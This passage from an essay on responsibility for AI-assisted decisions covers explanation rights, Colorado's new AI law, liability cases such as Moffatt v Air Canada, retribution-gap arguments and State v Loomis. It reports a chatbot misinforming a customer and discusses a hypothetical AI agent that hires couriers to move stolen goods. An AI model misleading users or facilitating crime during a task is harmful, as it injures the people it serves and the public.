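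A duty to corroborate is stronger than a duty to review, because the reviewer has to find support for the output, not just find nothing wrong with it. But that support may come from the same data the software used. Suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing a worker for an hour of idleness when his scanner had broken. A manager who checks the scanner's log will find an hour without scans and corroborate the recommendation. She would learn about the broken scanner if she talked to the worker, but the law allows interviews without requiring them. The law also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, so an employer who gives the software's recommendation slightly less weight than a supervisor's opinion may escape the duty.

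Laws of this kind can give someone like Lucie a human to argue with, but they cannot make that human attentive or brave, which most of the experiments on reviewers suggest is the difficult part.

### What counts as an explanation

A hearing is of little use to Lucie unless she knows what to argue against. The GDPR's preamble mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but preambles are not binding, and legislators had removed the right from Article 22. Lawyers argued for years over whether the right existed. The strongest basis for it was Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

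In February 2025, the Court of Justice settled much of the argument about how automated decisions must be explained. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had rated her a poor risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would meet that requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

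Lucie's bank would fail this test. It showed her a diagram of ten layers and a list of 100,000 numbers, which is roughly what the court ruled out. To comply, it could run her application again with one fact changed and tell her, for instance, that without the late card payments she would have scored 610. The bank could do this without understanding what any unit in the network represents, so even systems that nobody can fully interpret can meet the court's standard.

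It also lets the bank meet the standard with a selective explanation. With 100,000 facts about Lucie, there may be thousands of changes that would have got her the loan, and the bank chooses which ones to mention. It could truthfully tell her about the late payments and not mention that unfollowing the fans of French film would have worked just as well. Her explanation would then be correct but leave out the most objectionable thing about her score.

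Companies often refuse to explain decisions because their methods are trade secrets, and in *State v. Loomis* an American court accepted the use of a secret risk score at sentencing. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know.

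Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's right, it applies even if a human made the final decision. But it covers only high-risk systems, and only decisions that significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Although Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, it depends on their definition of a high-risk system, so people may not be able to make much use of it before December 2027.

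American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. The rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require a lender to state its principal reasons, and telling an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. In practice, she gets a short list of reasons, such as card balances that are too high for her credit limits. If the listed reasons were the ones that had lowered her score, an American Lucie would learn more from the first letter than the Lucie of the story learned from a whole conversation.

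### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required companies to give people the reasons for an adverse decision and to guard against discrimination by their systems. It never took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old law was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

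The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) avoids the problem with "solely" by covering any system whose output *materially influences* a decision about a person's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A system that meets this test would be covered even if a loan officer signed off on the decision.

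Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must describe in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. This is less than the old law required, because a bank could accurately describe SmartCredit's role without giving Lucie a reason for her score. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what companies must disclose, which could narrow this gap. The law also entitles Lucie to have wrong facts about her corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores". She could have a mistaken late payment removed from her record, but she would still need someone to reconsider her score of 550.

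For that, she may ask for *meaningful human review*. The definition is unusually good. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, the training to review it, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not default to the output. But the company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A bank that replaced its loan officers with SmartCredit to save money could argue that paying people to reread the files is not reasonable.

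Most of these duties would not apply to several of the systems in earlier sections. The law largely exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers. An insurer that used nH Predict on a patient in Colorado would therefore have to give her little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technology. The law also excludes technology used for fraud prevention, an exclusion that might cover a Colorado version of the Dutch tax office's risk flags.

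Enforcement also looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix the problem before he sues. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of one full-time employee. In Bovens's terms, the law names an actor and a forum but gives the forum almost no staff. Lucie could complain, but the law gives her no new right to sue.

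### When the company has no evidence to give

Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that an AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, software services and business rules that different companies control. EU law is getting better at identifying which company has the duty to explain the decision, but that company often lacks the evidence to do so, even when it is willing.

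The bank's records may show what went into an AI service and what came out, but not which version of the model was running, what instructions and documents it was given, which thresholds applied or how other software processed the result. Suppliers also update their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. If Lucie complains in October about a refusal in May, the bank can run her application again, but the model may have changed since. If it has, she could learn little about the refusal from the new result, and an explanation of the kind the Court of Justice suggested would be worthless.

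Colorado's law deals with part of this. Developers must give the companies that use their systems the information needed to explain decisions, and both must keep records for at least three years, which may include version numbers and logs of changes. But a company only has to pass on the details of the system and its data that the developer supplied. A developer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the company, and the company may withhold its own if it tells the applicant. Lucie could therefore receive a letter saying that information had been withheld from her, even if everyone in the chain obeyed the law.

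The SCHUFA ruling handles this better because it puts the duty on the party that has the evidence. This works well when one agency produces one score. When six companies each control part of the process, none may have enough information to explain the whole, and requiring each to explain its own part would leave Lucie to assemble the pieces. The simplest remedy is to require a complete record at the moment of decision, including the model version and settings, and to forbid the use of any system that cannot produce one. Storing these records would cost money, but a bank that can keep records of every card payment for years can presumably keep these too.

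### Making someone pay

Courts have had little trouble deciding who is liable when a company's software misinforms a customer. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him the refund. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, the tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that the airline owed Moffatt about C$812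 including interest and fees.

California has since written a similar principle into statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not claim as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under Colorado's new law, using an automated system is likewise no defence to any legal obligation. These rules block the most convenient use of Matthias's argument, but they don't make anyone liable automatically. A defendant in California can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it, and that may be enough to win an ordinary negligence case.

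The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

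The directive would help a patient who was sent for unnecessary surgery because of a false alarm from Matthias's cancer software. She would not have to find out who trained the software or what they could have foreseen. But she would still need to show a defect, and a false alarm is not obviously a defect in software that is known to raise some. The directive would not help Lucie, whose only loss is a mortgage, because it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data.

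In 2022 the European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases closer to Lucie's. It would have made it easier to sue over someone's fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone in Lucie's position in Europe can still claim compensation if the bank broke the GDPR, but an accurate and properly explained refusal based on a bad model would probably not qualify.

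Liability can also reach the supplier of a system. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from the company Workday and got none of them. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. Workday replied that it made no hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, since they had allegedly delegated rejecting and recommending applicants to its software. In May 2025, she allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join an age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. If the theory holds, a supplier that does an employer's work takes on some of the employer's legal duties, which would give each less incentive to blame the other.

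Colorado law requires courts to divide liability in discrimination cases between the developer and the company that used the system, according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only for uses it intended or advertised. The law voids any contract clause that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Dividing liability by fault is sensible when two companies have different amounts of control, but an applicant may not be able to find out which was more at fault, because the companies are likely to hold the evidence.

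### A payer and a culprit

A liable party is often blameworthy too, but only liability can be transferred. A company can insure itself against liability, and Colorado's law expressly leaves it free to do so, but an insurer cannot take on a manager's guilt. When a company pays, the cost may fall on shareholders who had never heard of the system, while the executive who ignored warnings about it keeps her bonus.

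Most serious crimes require a guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers an AI agent that hires people through online job platforms to carry out parts of a crime. Suppose the agent pays a courier to move a parcel of stolen goods. The courier doesn't know what is in the parcel, the user may have asked only for something legal, and the law does not recognise the agent as having a mind, so there may be nobody to hold criminally responsible.

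Krook thinks that holding the agent itself responsible would be impractical. He proposes that users and the people they hire through the agent should be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Under his proposal, knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards would be an offence requiring intent, and developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability for common risks is easier to defend than it sounds. If everyone knows that agents given a credit card sometimes break the law, a user who takes no precautions is careless and therefore partly at fault. Where a risk was not widely known, a conviction would condemn someone who had done nothing wrong. Making the same person pay for the damage would be much less unfair, because having to pay compensation doesn't imply wrongdoing.

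Deciding who pays therefore closes the financial gap, but it closes the moral gap only if money was all that anyone owed. Simpson and Müller could accept that money is enough for accidents that happen despite every reasonable precaution, because they think no one is to blame for them. Kiener could not, because he thinks people who contribute to a harm owe an answer for it even if they are blameless. Air Canada, for example, paid Moffatt but gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so he never learned why it had misled him.

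Strict liability may even make the answer harder to get. The families suing UnitedHealth obtained an order for documents about staff targets and discipline partly because they must show how the company really made its decisions. A patient who can win by proving a product was defective has less need to ask who knew about the defect, and the manufacturer has good reason to settle before she asks.

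## Why should a person have to answer for a decision?

Suppose the bank found an error in Lucie's file, gave her the mortgage and compensated her for the months she had spent renting. She might still want to speak to whoever was in charge. People disagree about whether that wish is for something valuable or is only left over from when loan officers made the decisions.

Someone who must answer for her decisions has a reason to be careful. She can explain them and put things right for the people she harms, and it may be fair to blame her. If she works for a government, she also connects its power to the public it acts for. Insurance, audits and compensation can do some of this without her. Many arguments for keeping a human decision-maker show only that somebody must answer for the system, which that person could do without reviewing individual cases.

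### What insurance and audits can replace

People usually take more care when carelessness has consequences for them. Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), compares this to the law of supply and demand, arguing that if the consequences of causing harm become milder for those who cause it, there will be more harm. Fear of blame or punishment cannot deter a machine that feels nothing. Champagne likens such machines to sociopaths, who may behave well most of the time but do not care what others think of them.

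*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) replies that people can prevent harm without punishing anyone. If a hiring algorithm ignores every woman's cover letter, a programmer may be able to stop the harm by correcting the algorithm. But somebody needs a motive to correct it. The Australian government could have stopped averaging people's incomes at any time, yet it carried on for years after the public criticism began. An auditor with the power to shut a system down would give an organisation a motive, and so would an insurer that raised its premium after every proven error. Neither requires a human to decide individual cases. Flat-rate insurance would weaken the motive, since a careless bank would pay no more than a careful one.

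Money is the easiest kind of redress to provide. The legal philosopher John Danaher points out in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that strict liability or a social insurance fund could pay victims even when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Reversing a decision takes someone with the authority to do so, but that can be an appeals officer who didn't make the original decision. An apology is harder to provide. Da Silva doubts that a new chief executive can genuinely apologise for conduct she played no part in. Kiener suggests in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022) that people can take responsibility for a harm simply by declaring that they do. If so, the new chief executive could at least come to owe Lucie an answer.

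A victim may also want a public sign that someone wronged her. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that punishment can provide one, but argues that people can affirm a victim's dignity in other ways, such as by holding a funeral for a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon. The example is weak, because mourners would honour the soldier the same way if he had died of an illness. A public finding of fault, like the royal commission's report on Robodebt, is a better substitute because it can state that people acted wrongly even if none of them goes to prison.

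Reasons are harder for an outsider to supply. Maximilian Kiener (2023) examines accounts of answerability on which people must explain, justify or excuse their conduct because it is connected with their moral agency, rather than because explaining would do any good. An auditor could tell Lucie that her late card payments had lowered her score, perhaps more accurately than the bank could. But if she asked why payments from her early twenties should still count against her, the auditor could only reply that this was how the bank's system worked. Somebody at the bank has to defend using such a system or stop using it.

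### The retribution gap

Blame is harder to replace than money. Danaher separates a *compensation gap*, in which nobody has a duty to pay the victim, from a *retribution gap*, in which people want to see someone punished but nobody deserves it. His argument for the second goes roughly as follows:

1. When an agent causes a serious harm, people look for someone to blame and punish, either the agent itself or whoever was in charge of it.
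2. As people give robots more work, robots will cause more harm.
3. So people will want to blame the robots, or the people who made them.
4. Often neither will deserve it.
5. So people will often want retribution when nobody deserves punishment.

The evidence for the first step comes from psychology experiments, in which people punish those who break a group's rules, even at a loss to themselves. They also tend to base the punishment on what the offender deserves rather than on what would deter others, even when they say they favour deterrence. The second step can hold even if robots are safer than people, because a small risk per machine can add up to a lot of harm if there are enough machines.

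The fourth step is the most disputed. Danaher thinks people deserve retribution only if they intended the harm, or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. He doubts that robots can have the necessary states of mind, and his reasoning about their makers is much like Matthias's.

A firm believer in retribution could answer that there is no gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this, but the gap he describes is between people's desire to punish someone and the lack of anyone who deserves it. He worries that people who cannot satisfy that desire may pick a scapegoat, or lose respect for a legal system that punishes nobody and take revenge themselves. He also thinks opponents of retribution could use such cases to argue that the law should try to reduce harm instead.

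Events in Arizona support some of this. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. People near Phoenix slashed the tyres of self-driving vans and threw rocks at them, apparently in retaliation, although the vans belonged to Waymo, not Uber. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, so this was not a retribution gap, but the person in the driver's seat was the only one convicted.

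People might satisfy the wish for retribution by blaming the robot. In the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, Basil Fawlty beats his broken-down car with a branch and seems to feel better. A 2006 study by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds found that people blamed a delivery robot more if it had more autonomy, and less if it explained what it was doing. Danaher points out that a manufacturer could exploit such habits by building robots that look human and explain little, so that customers blame the robots and not the company.

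Another suggestion is to treat executives like military commanders, who answer for what their troops do. In 1946 American authorities executed General Tomoyuki Yamashita for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines, although he had allegedly lost contact with them and known nothing about the crimes. A rule that executives knew in advance would be fairer. But it could still punish people for things they couldn't prevent, and it might discourage a company from selling a car that would save lives.

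In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), Steven Kraaijeveld argues that people's retributive intuitions do not justify punishing anyone when a robot causes harm and no one is clearly to blame. He thinks people should try to control those intuitions in such cases, as they would an unwanted bias. Someone could agree with him about robots and still think that murderers deserve their sentences.

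Whoever is right about retribution, it is a weak reason to keep humans in charge of ordinary decisions. Few people want anyone to go to prison over a refused mortgage. An organisation that kept a human in the process to give the public someone to punish would be deliberately creating Elish's moral crumple zone.

### When a gap might be welcome

Six years later, Danaher (2022) argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are worth having. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and meeting one does not cancel the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may be right to choose the younger and still feel that she failed the older.

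Danaher borrows an explanation of this feeling from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If you believe you got married on a Friday and the calendar shows it was a Saturday, you drop the old belief. But if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and you choose Aruba, you may still wish you had seen New York. Williams thought that conflicting obligations are like the two holidays, so a doctor can regret a choice without thinking it was wrong.

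People faced with a tragic choice sometimes persuade themselves that there is no conflict. They can also hand the choice to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt and blame. Handing it to another person often only moves the suffering, as when social media companies spare their users from horrifying posts by paying moderators to look at them. A machine presumably does not suffer, so a hospital that let software choose between patients would spare its doctors without burdening anyone else. It would lose this advantage if it searched for a person to blame for each death, so Danaher would not try to fill the gap in responsibility.

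Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust. He also warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions. Doctors could toss a coin instead of using AI, and Danaher agrees that a lottery is sometimes best, but he thinks someone dividing a budget among several hospitals needs a system that weighs the competing claims.

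The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci raises a more serious objection. Managers who let a machine divide a hospital's budget would have been responsible for the result if they had divided it themselves, and he doesn't see why using a machine should change that. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute over a field. They may be blameless for going to the arbitrator even if the ruling is bad. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an arbitrator is a person who can give reasons for the ruling. Danaher also argues that nobody should be blamed for a tragic outcome, whoever decides. This is more persuasive, but it weakens the case for the machine. If the doctor doesn't deserve blame, people could stop blaming her and let her go on deciding. Danaher would presumably answer that people are bad at withholding blame and that she would still blame herself.

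Software can also make the burden heavier. Someone who programs the choice between the patients must state exactly how much each consideration counts, whereas a doctor can leave it vague. Danaher concedes this, and suggests that it may sometimes be better to use a system that does not reveal how it balances them. This is the least attractive part of his proposal, because it hides the conflict from the people in charge, which comes close to the self-deception that he ranks lowest among the ways of coping. It also leaves the older patient's family without reasons, so they would be worse off for the sake of the doctor's relief.

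An organisation could also call a decision tragic to avoid blame. Arkansas might have said this about its cuts to home care, since the money was limited and any way of sharing it would have disappointed someone. Danaher wants organisations to discuss openly, before they delegate a choice, whether it really is tragic, and he would use insurance funds to pay for unexpected harm. An organisation that followed this advice would have to defend its use of the system in public. His proposal is therefore less radical than it sounds, because the family could still question someone even though nobody would take the blame for a particular outcome.

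### Königs's two challenges

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs puts the burden of proof on those who worry about such gaps. He challenges them to say when the gaps occur, since a negligent engineer is plausibly to blame no matter how autonomous her product is. He then asks why anyone should be concerned about the gaps that remain.

One answer is that people will stop taking care if they never have to answer for the results. Königs replies, as Champagne reports, that responsibility gaps can plausibly arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. A carmaker that skips its safety tests is to blame for a resulting crash, so it still has a reason to run them. Königs also rejects Sparrow's concern that gaps violate the rules of just conduct in war.

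Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, as a calamity is, so it makes no sense to say that one exists but is nothing to worry about. Königs anticipated this. He says that if "responsibility gap" means a problematic absence of responsibility, then he denies that there are any. Champagne would count that as incremental progress because it is at least consistent, but the reply changes only the label. If a car kills a child and no one is to blame, a definition cannot settle whether the parents have lost anything by having nobody to blame.

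Champagne has a better argument about unpredictable machines. Königs wants engineers to do more to foresee and limit harm, but Champagne thinks nobody can do this for a machine that truly makes its own decisions. He compares such a machine to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which fires cartoon cowboys who choose their own direction. If one of them hit a bystander, it would seem unfair to blame the police officer who pulled the trigger, but much less unfair to blame whoever gave the police such a gun. Champagne wants companies either to keep such machines off the market or to accept publicly, before releasing them, that they will answer for the harm, and Königs could agree with most of that.

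Their disagreement matters most for harms that follow from careful decisions. Da Silva suggests that a gap may be bad in one respect without being bad overall, which seems right for a self-driving car that kills far fewer people than human drivers do. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the dispute to an older one about *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment and gratitude. Someone who thinks resentment is central to holding people responsible will feel that something is missing when there is nobody to resent, but someone who values responsibility for its effects will not, provided that audits and insurance produce the same effects.

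### Should some decisions always stay with people?

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how easily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do certain jobs, such as judging and psychotherapy, even if they could. He conceded that a computer might reach the correct verdict, but thought it would do so on grounds that no human should accept, because human concerns are alien to it. A human judge who sends a man to prison has some idea of what it means to lose years with one's children.

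Weizenbaum also argued, more cautiously, that since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, nobody should yet give them work that needs wisdom. If someone built a wise computer, this argument would no longer apply, but the one about alien concerns still might, because a machine could give excellent advice about prison and still have no life of its own to lose there.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum found the question obscene. In a review called *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), McCarthy defended the question, provided it meant what people could *eventually* tell a computer. He wrote that it would be moral to use computer programs as psychotherapists if they cured people, though he doubted that computer science could produce such programs. He also warned that moralising as vague as Weizenbaum's invites abuse by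 those in power.

McCarthy's standard works well in medicine, because patient and doctor usually agree about what counts as a cure. It is harder to apply in court. If a judge gives a robber four years, nothing that happens later will show that three would have been wrong.

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor argued that the nature of computers could not settle the question. He thought people should instead ask what a computer is competent to do, how that competence has been demonstrated, and why, given their basic goals and values, it would be better to use the computer than a human. He made one lasting exception, that computers should never decide what those basic goals and values are. The exception fits the test, because people need some goals and values to measure the computer's competence against.

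Weizenbaum's concern can count as a value in Moor's test. If people care about having a human judge for its own sake, that preference counts against using a machine, and they have to decide how many mistakes they would tolerate to keep the human. Weizenbaum would have objected to treating a human judge as something to trade for fewer mistakes.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq looked for a legal basis for a right to have a human decide. He considered whether human decisions are more accurate, whether people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, whether machines treat people as types rather than as individuals, and whether machine decisions harm third parties. He concluded that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision. Officials also make mistakes, hide their reasons and judge people by type. Huq would usually prefer a right to a well-calibrated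 machine decision, which people could enforce in court to address problems such as discrimination and invasion of privacy.

His conclusion leaves room for a narrower right in particular cases. It also leaves Lucie with a difficulty, because statisticians call a score calibrated if its predictions are right for groups. If SmartCredit gives 1,000 applicants each a 20 per cent chance of default and about 200 default, that score is calibrated, but SmartCredit may still have given it to Lucie because of her taste in French film.

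### Legitimate authority

Lucie can try another bank, but she cannot simply choose another government if hers wants to fine or imprison her. So a government needs more than good results to justify its decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, another article from 2016, Danaher argued that people must also be able to understand public decisions and take part in making them. Very effective systems threaten this because officials have good reason to rely on them, which may leave citizens with little part in the decisions. People have long had the same worry about rule by experts, who might govern well and still lack the right to govern.

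In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that people who use computer systems to exercise power must be able to explain their decisions to the political community as a whole. Reasonably competent members of that community should be able to work out whether those people have the right to use the power and are using it properly. Private explanations would therefore not be enough, even if they satisfied everyone who received one, because other citizens also have a stake in how their government behaves.

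These arguments count against systems that are secret or that nobody can explain, even if they are accurate, but they do not show that a human has to decide each case. If a legislature authorised a simple program, published its rules and could repeal them, citizens would have much of what Danaher and Lazar want.

### A benefit renewal and a prison sentence

Suppose a pensioner applies to renew her housing benefit. Her income is below the limit set by law, and nothing has changed since last year. Suppose also that a court has to sentence a man who has pleaded guilty to robbery, and the law allows anything from two to eight years.

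Almost everyone in these debates could accept a machine renewing the pensioner's benefit. An auditor can demonstrate the machine's competence by comparing its decisions with the law. The work requires little of the wisdom Weizenbaum had in mind, and citizens can read the rule. Nobody faces a tragic choice, so the machine would not be sparing an official any guilt.

A refusal is different because the pensioner may not be able to pay her rent if the machine wrongly rejects her for earning too much. She needs somebody who can look at her bank statements and overrule it. A sensible office could therefore let software approve renewals and send every doubtful case to a person. This would keep most of the speed, since most people in her position qualify. It would also satisfy Huq better than a human decision for everyone, which would make thousands of pensioners wait for an official to confirm the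 machine's result.

Weizenbaum would refuse to let a machine sentence a robber, however good it was, whereas Moor would first ask what the machine is good at. Researchers can test whether it predicts new offences, but a sentence also reflects how serious the robbery was and how much mercy the robber deserves, and people disagree about how to weigh these. A machine that decided for itself how to weigh them would be close to deciding the basic values that Moor reserves for people. So on present evidence Moor's test also favours the judge, but that could change if people agreed on what makes a good sentence.

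Danaher's defence of responsibility gaps might support letting a machine decide. When a judge sentences a robber, the victim may have a claim to a serious punishment, the robber's children need their father, and the judge may lie awake whatever she decides. Leaving the sentence to a machine would spare her that distress. But people who never feel the weight of imprisoning anyone might find it easier to imprison more. Die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues give this fear some support, since people cheated most when they could set a dial and leave the rest to the machine. No experiment seems to have tested this on sentencing.

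If experienced judges read thousands of sentencing decisions without knowing who had written them, and regularly preferred the machine's to their colleagues', McCarthy and Moor would have a good reason to consider using the machine. Danaher and Lazar would want to know whether the public could understand how it worked and get rid of it. Weizenbaum would not change his mind, because he had already granted that the machine might be right. But he would then have to tell prisoners that they were serving longer than they deserved so that a human could sentence them, and they might not accept that reason.

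### Do people find a human hearing fairer?

In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the American public to judge the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. On the whole, participants thought the proceedings before a human were fairer. The difference shrank if the AI judge gave the person a hearing and made a decision that people could interpret. An AI judge that did both seemed roughly as fair as a human who did neither. This comparison favors the AI, because a court that can offer a hearing before an AI judge could often offer one before a human.

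The participants preferred the human mainly because they expected a more accurate result and a more thorough look at the case. Doubts about whether an AI judge could understand the person's point of view mattered less. This suggests that many people are closer to Moor's view than to Weizenbaum's, and that proof of the machine's accuracy might persuade some of them.

The type of decision matters too. Min Kyung Lee (2018) asked 228 people about decisions at work. They thought an algorithm was about as fair as a manager at assigning tasks and scheduling shifts, but less fair at hiring people and evaluating their work. David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon (2020) found that people expect an algorithm to reduce a person to a few numbers and leave out the context, which likely explains the difference. A system that asked the pensioner whether anything unusual had happened that year, and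 used her answer, might partly address this complaint.

Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) surveyed 958 Dutch adults, who often rated automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher, including some decisions with serious consequences. All of these studies are several years old, and their participants mostly judged imaginary cases, so a real defendant in 2026 might feel differently.

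Ratings of fairness are also easy to sway. Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that the outcome affected their ratings more than being told the algorithm was heavily biased against some groups. A government that relied on such ratings could improve them by approving more applications, or by holding hearings that had no effect on the result. After such a hearing, the pensioner might go home satisfied even though the program she told her story to had already refused her.

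## What does an AI system's output mean, and who is speaking?

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses an offender's record and an interview to estimate how likely he is to offend again. The scores put Loomis in the high-risk range. The judge told him that the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and sentenced him to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

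Loomis objected that he could not check the score because the company kept its formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, but it told judges not to let a score determine a sentence and required reports to carry warnings about the scores' limits. One warning was that COMPAS, because it works from data about groups, can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. On the court's reading, the score was about people who resemble Loomis, although the sentencing judge had been talking about Loomis himself.

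### Who said that Loomis was high risk?

Cappelen and Dever discuss the case and ask what could make such a score mean anything. It is also surprisingly hard to say who called Loomis high risk.

Perhaps no one claimed that Loomis was "high risk". The words might work like a starting pistol, which makes people run without telling them anything, so it can go off too early but can't be false. But the judge later said that he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. If so, the score prompted nothing, yet it still seemed to be a claim about Loomis that could be true or false.

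The judge spoke about Loomis's risk, but he presented it as a finding from another source, as he might have quoted a psychiatrist. The score was already in the report when he read it. Another judge who read the same report and disagreed with it would have been disagreeing with the score, not with her colleague.

The programmers are a plausible candidate even though they had never heard of Loomis, because people often write messages to and about strangers. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, by Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić, gives the example of a bank's form letter, in which "you" refers to a customer its designers never met. It also cites earlier work according to which such traditional software can speak as a proxy for the people who design and deploy it. People at the company decided which facts COMPAS would count and how it would label the result, so they may have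 said in advance that anyone with a record and answers like Loomis's is high risk. This account works less well for SmartCredit, because its programmers do not know what rule it learned. They could truthfully say that they had never claimed anything about fans of French film.

Finally, COMPAS itself may have said it. This fits the judge's words best, but people who say things normally have beliefs and intend to share them, and nobody thinks a scoring formula does. Which answer is right may affect whom Loomis can blame, and it also affects whether there was any claim for him to dispute.

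### Alfred's doubt

In Cappelen and Dever's book, a sceptic called Alfred, who thinks that people who build AI don't need philosophers, defends the view that an AI system's output only prompts action. He and a philosopher discuss a program that examines photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer.

Programmers can't give a program's output a meaning just by labelling it. Suppose a programmer changes only the words on the screen, so that a photograph of a dangerous mole now brings up the verdict that the patient is guilty of murder. The program still sorts moles exactly as it did before, and the verdict is no reason to arrest the patient. This example does little to weaken Alfred's position, though, because he can agree that the words are only decoration and add that what matters is whether the doctor removes the mole.

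Alfred compares the program to a hammer, which carpenters use without asking what it means. The philosopher replies that the program is an informational tool. A doctor uses it to learn about the mole, not to do anything to it, and then decides what to do. She can therefore misunderstand its output, which a carpenter can't do with a hammer, even if he misuses it. If she took an output of 0.9 to be the chance that the mole was harmless, when it was the chance of cancer, she would send a sick patient home even though the program was working correctly.

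Alfred then says that only good results matter. If patients live longer when their doctors use the program, he says, hospitals should use it even if its outputs mean nothing. Cappelen and Dever say they have not refuted him. They are right not to claim more, because Alfred can compare the outputs with biopsies, count the deaths, and describe all of this without using the word "meaning".

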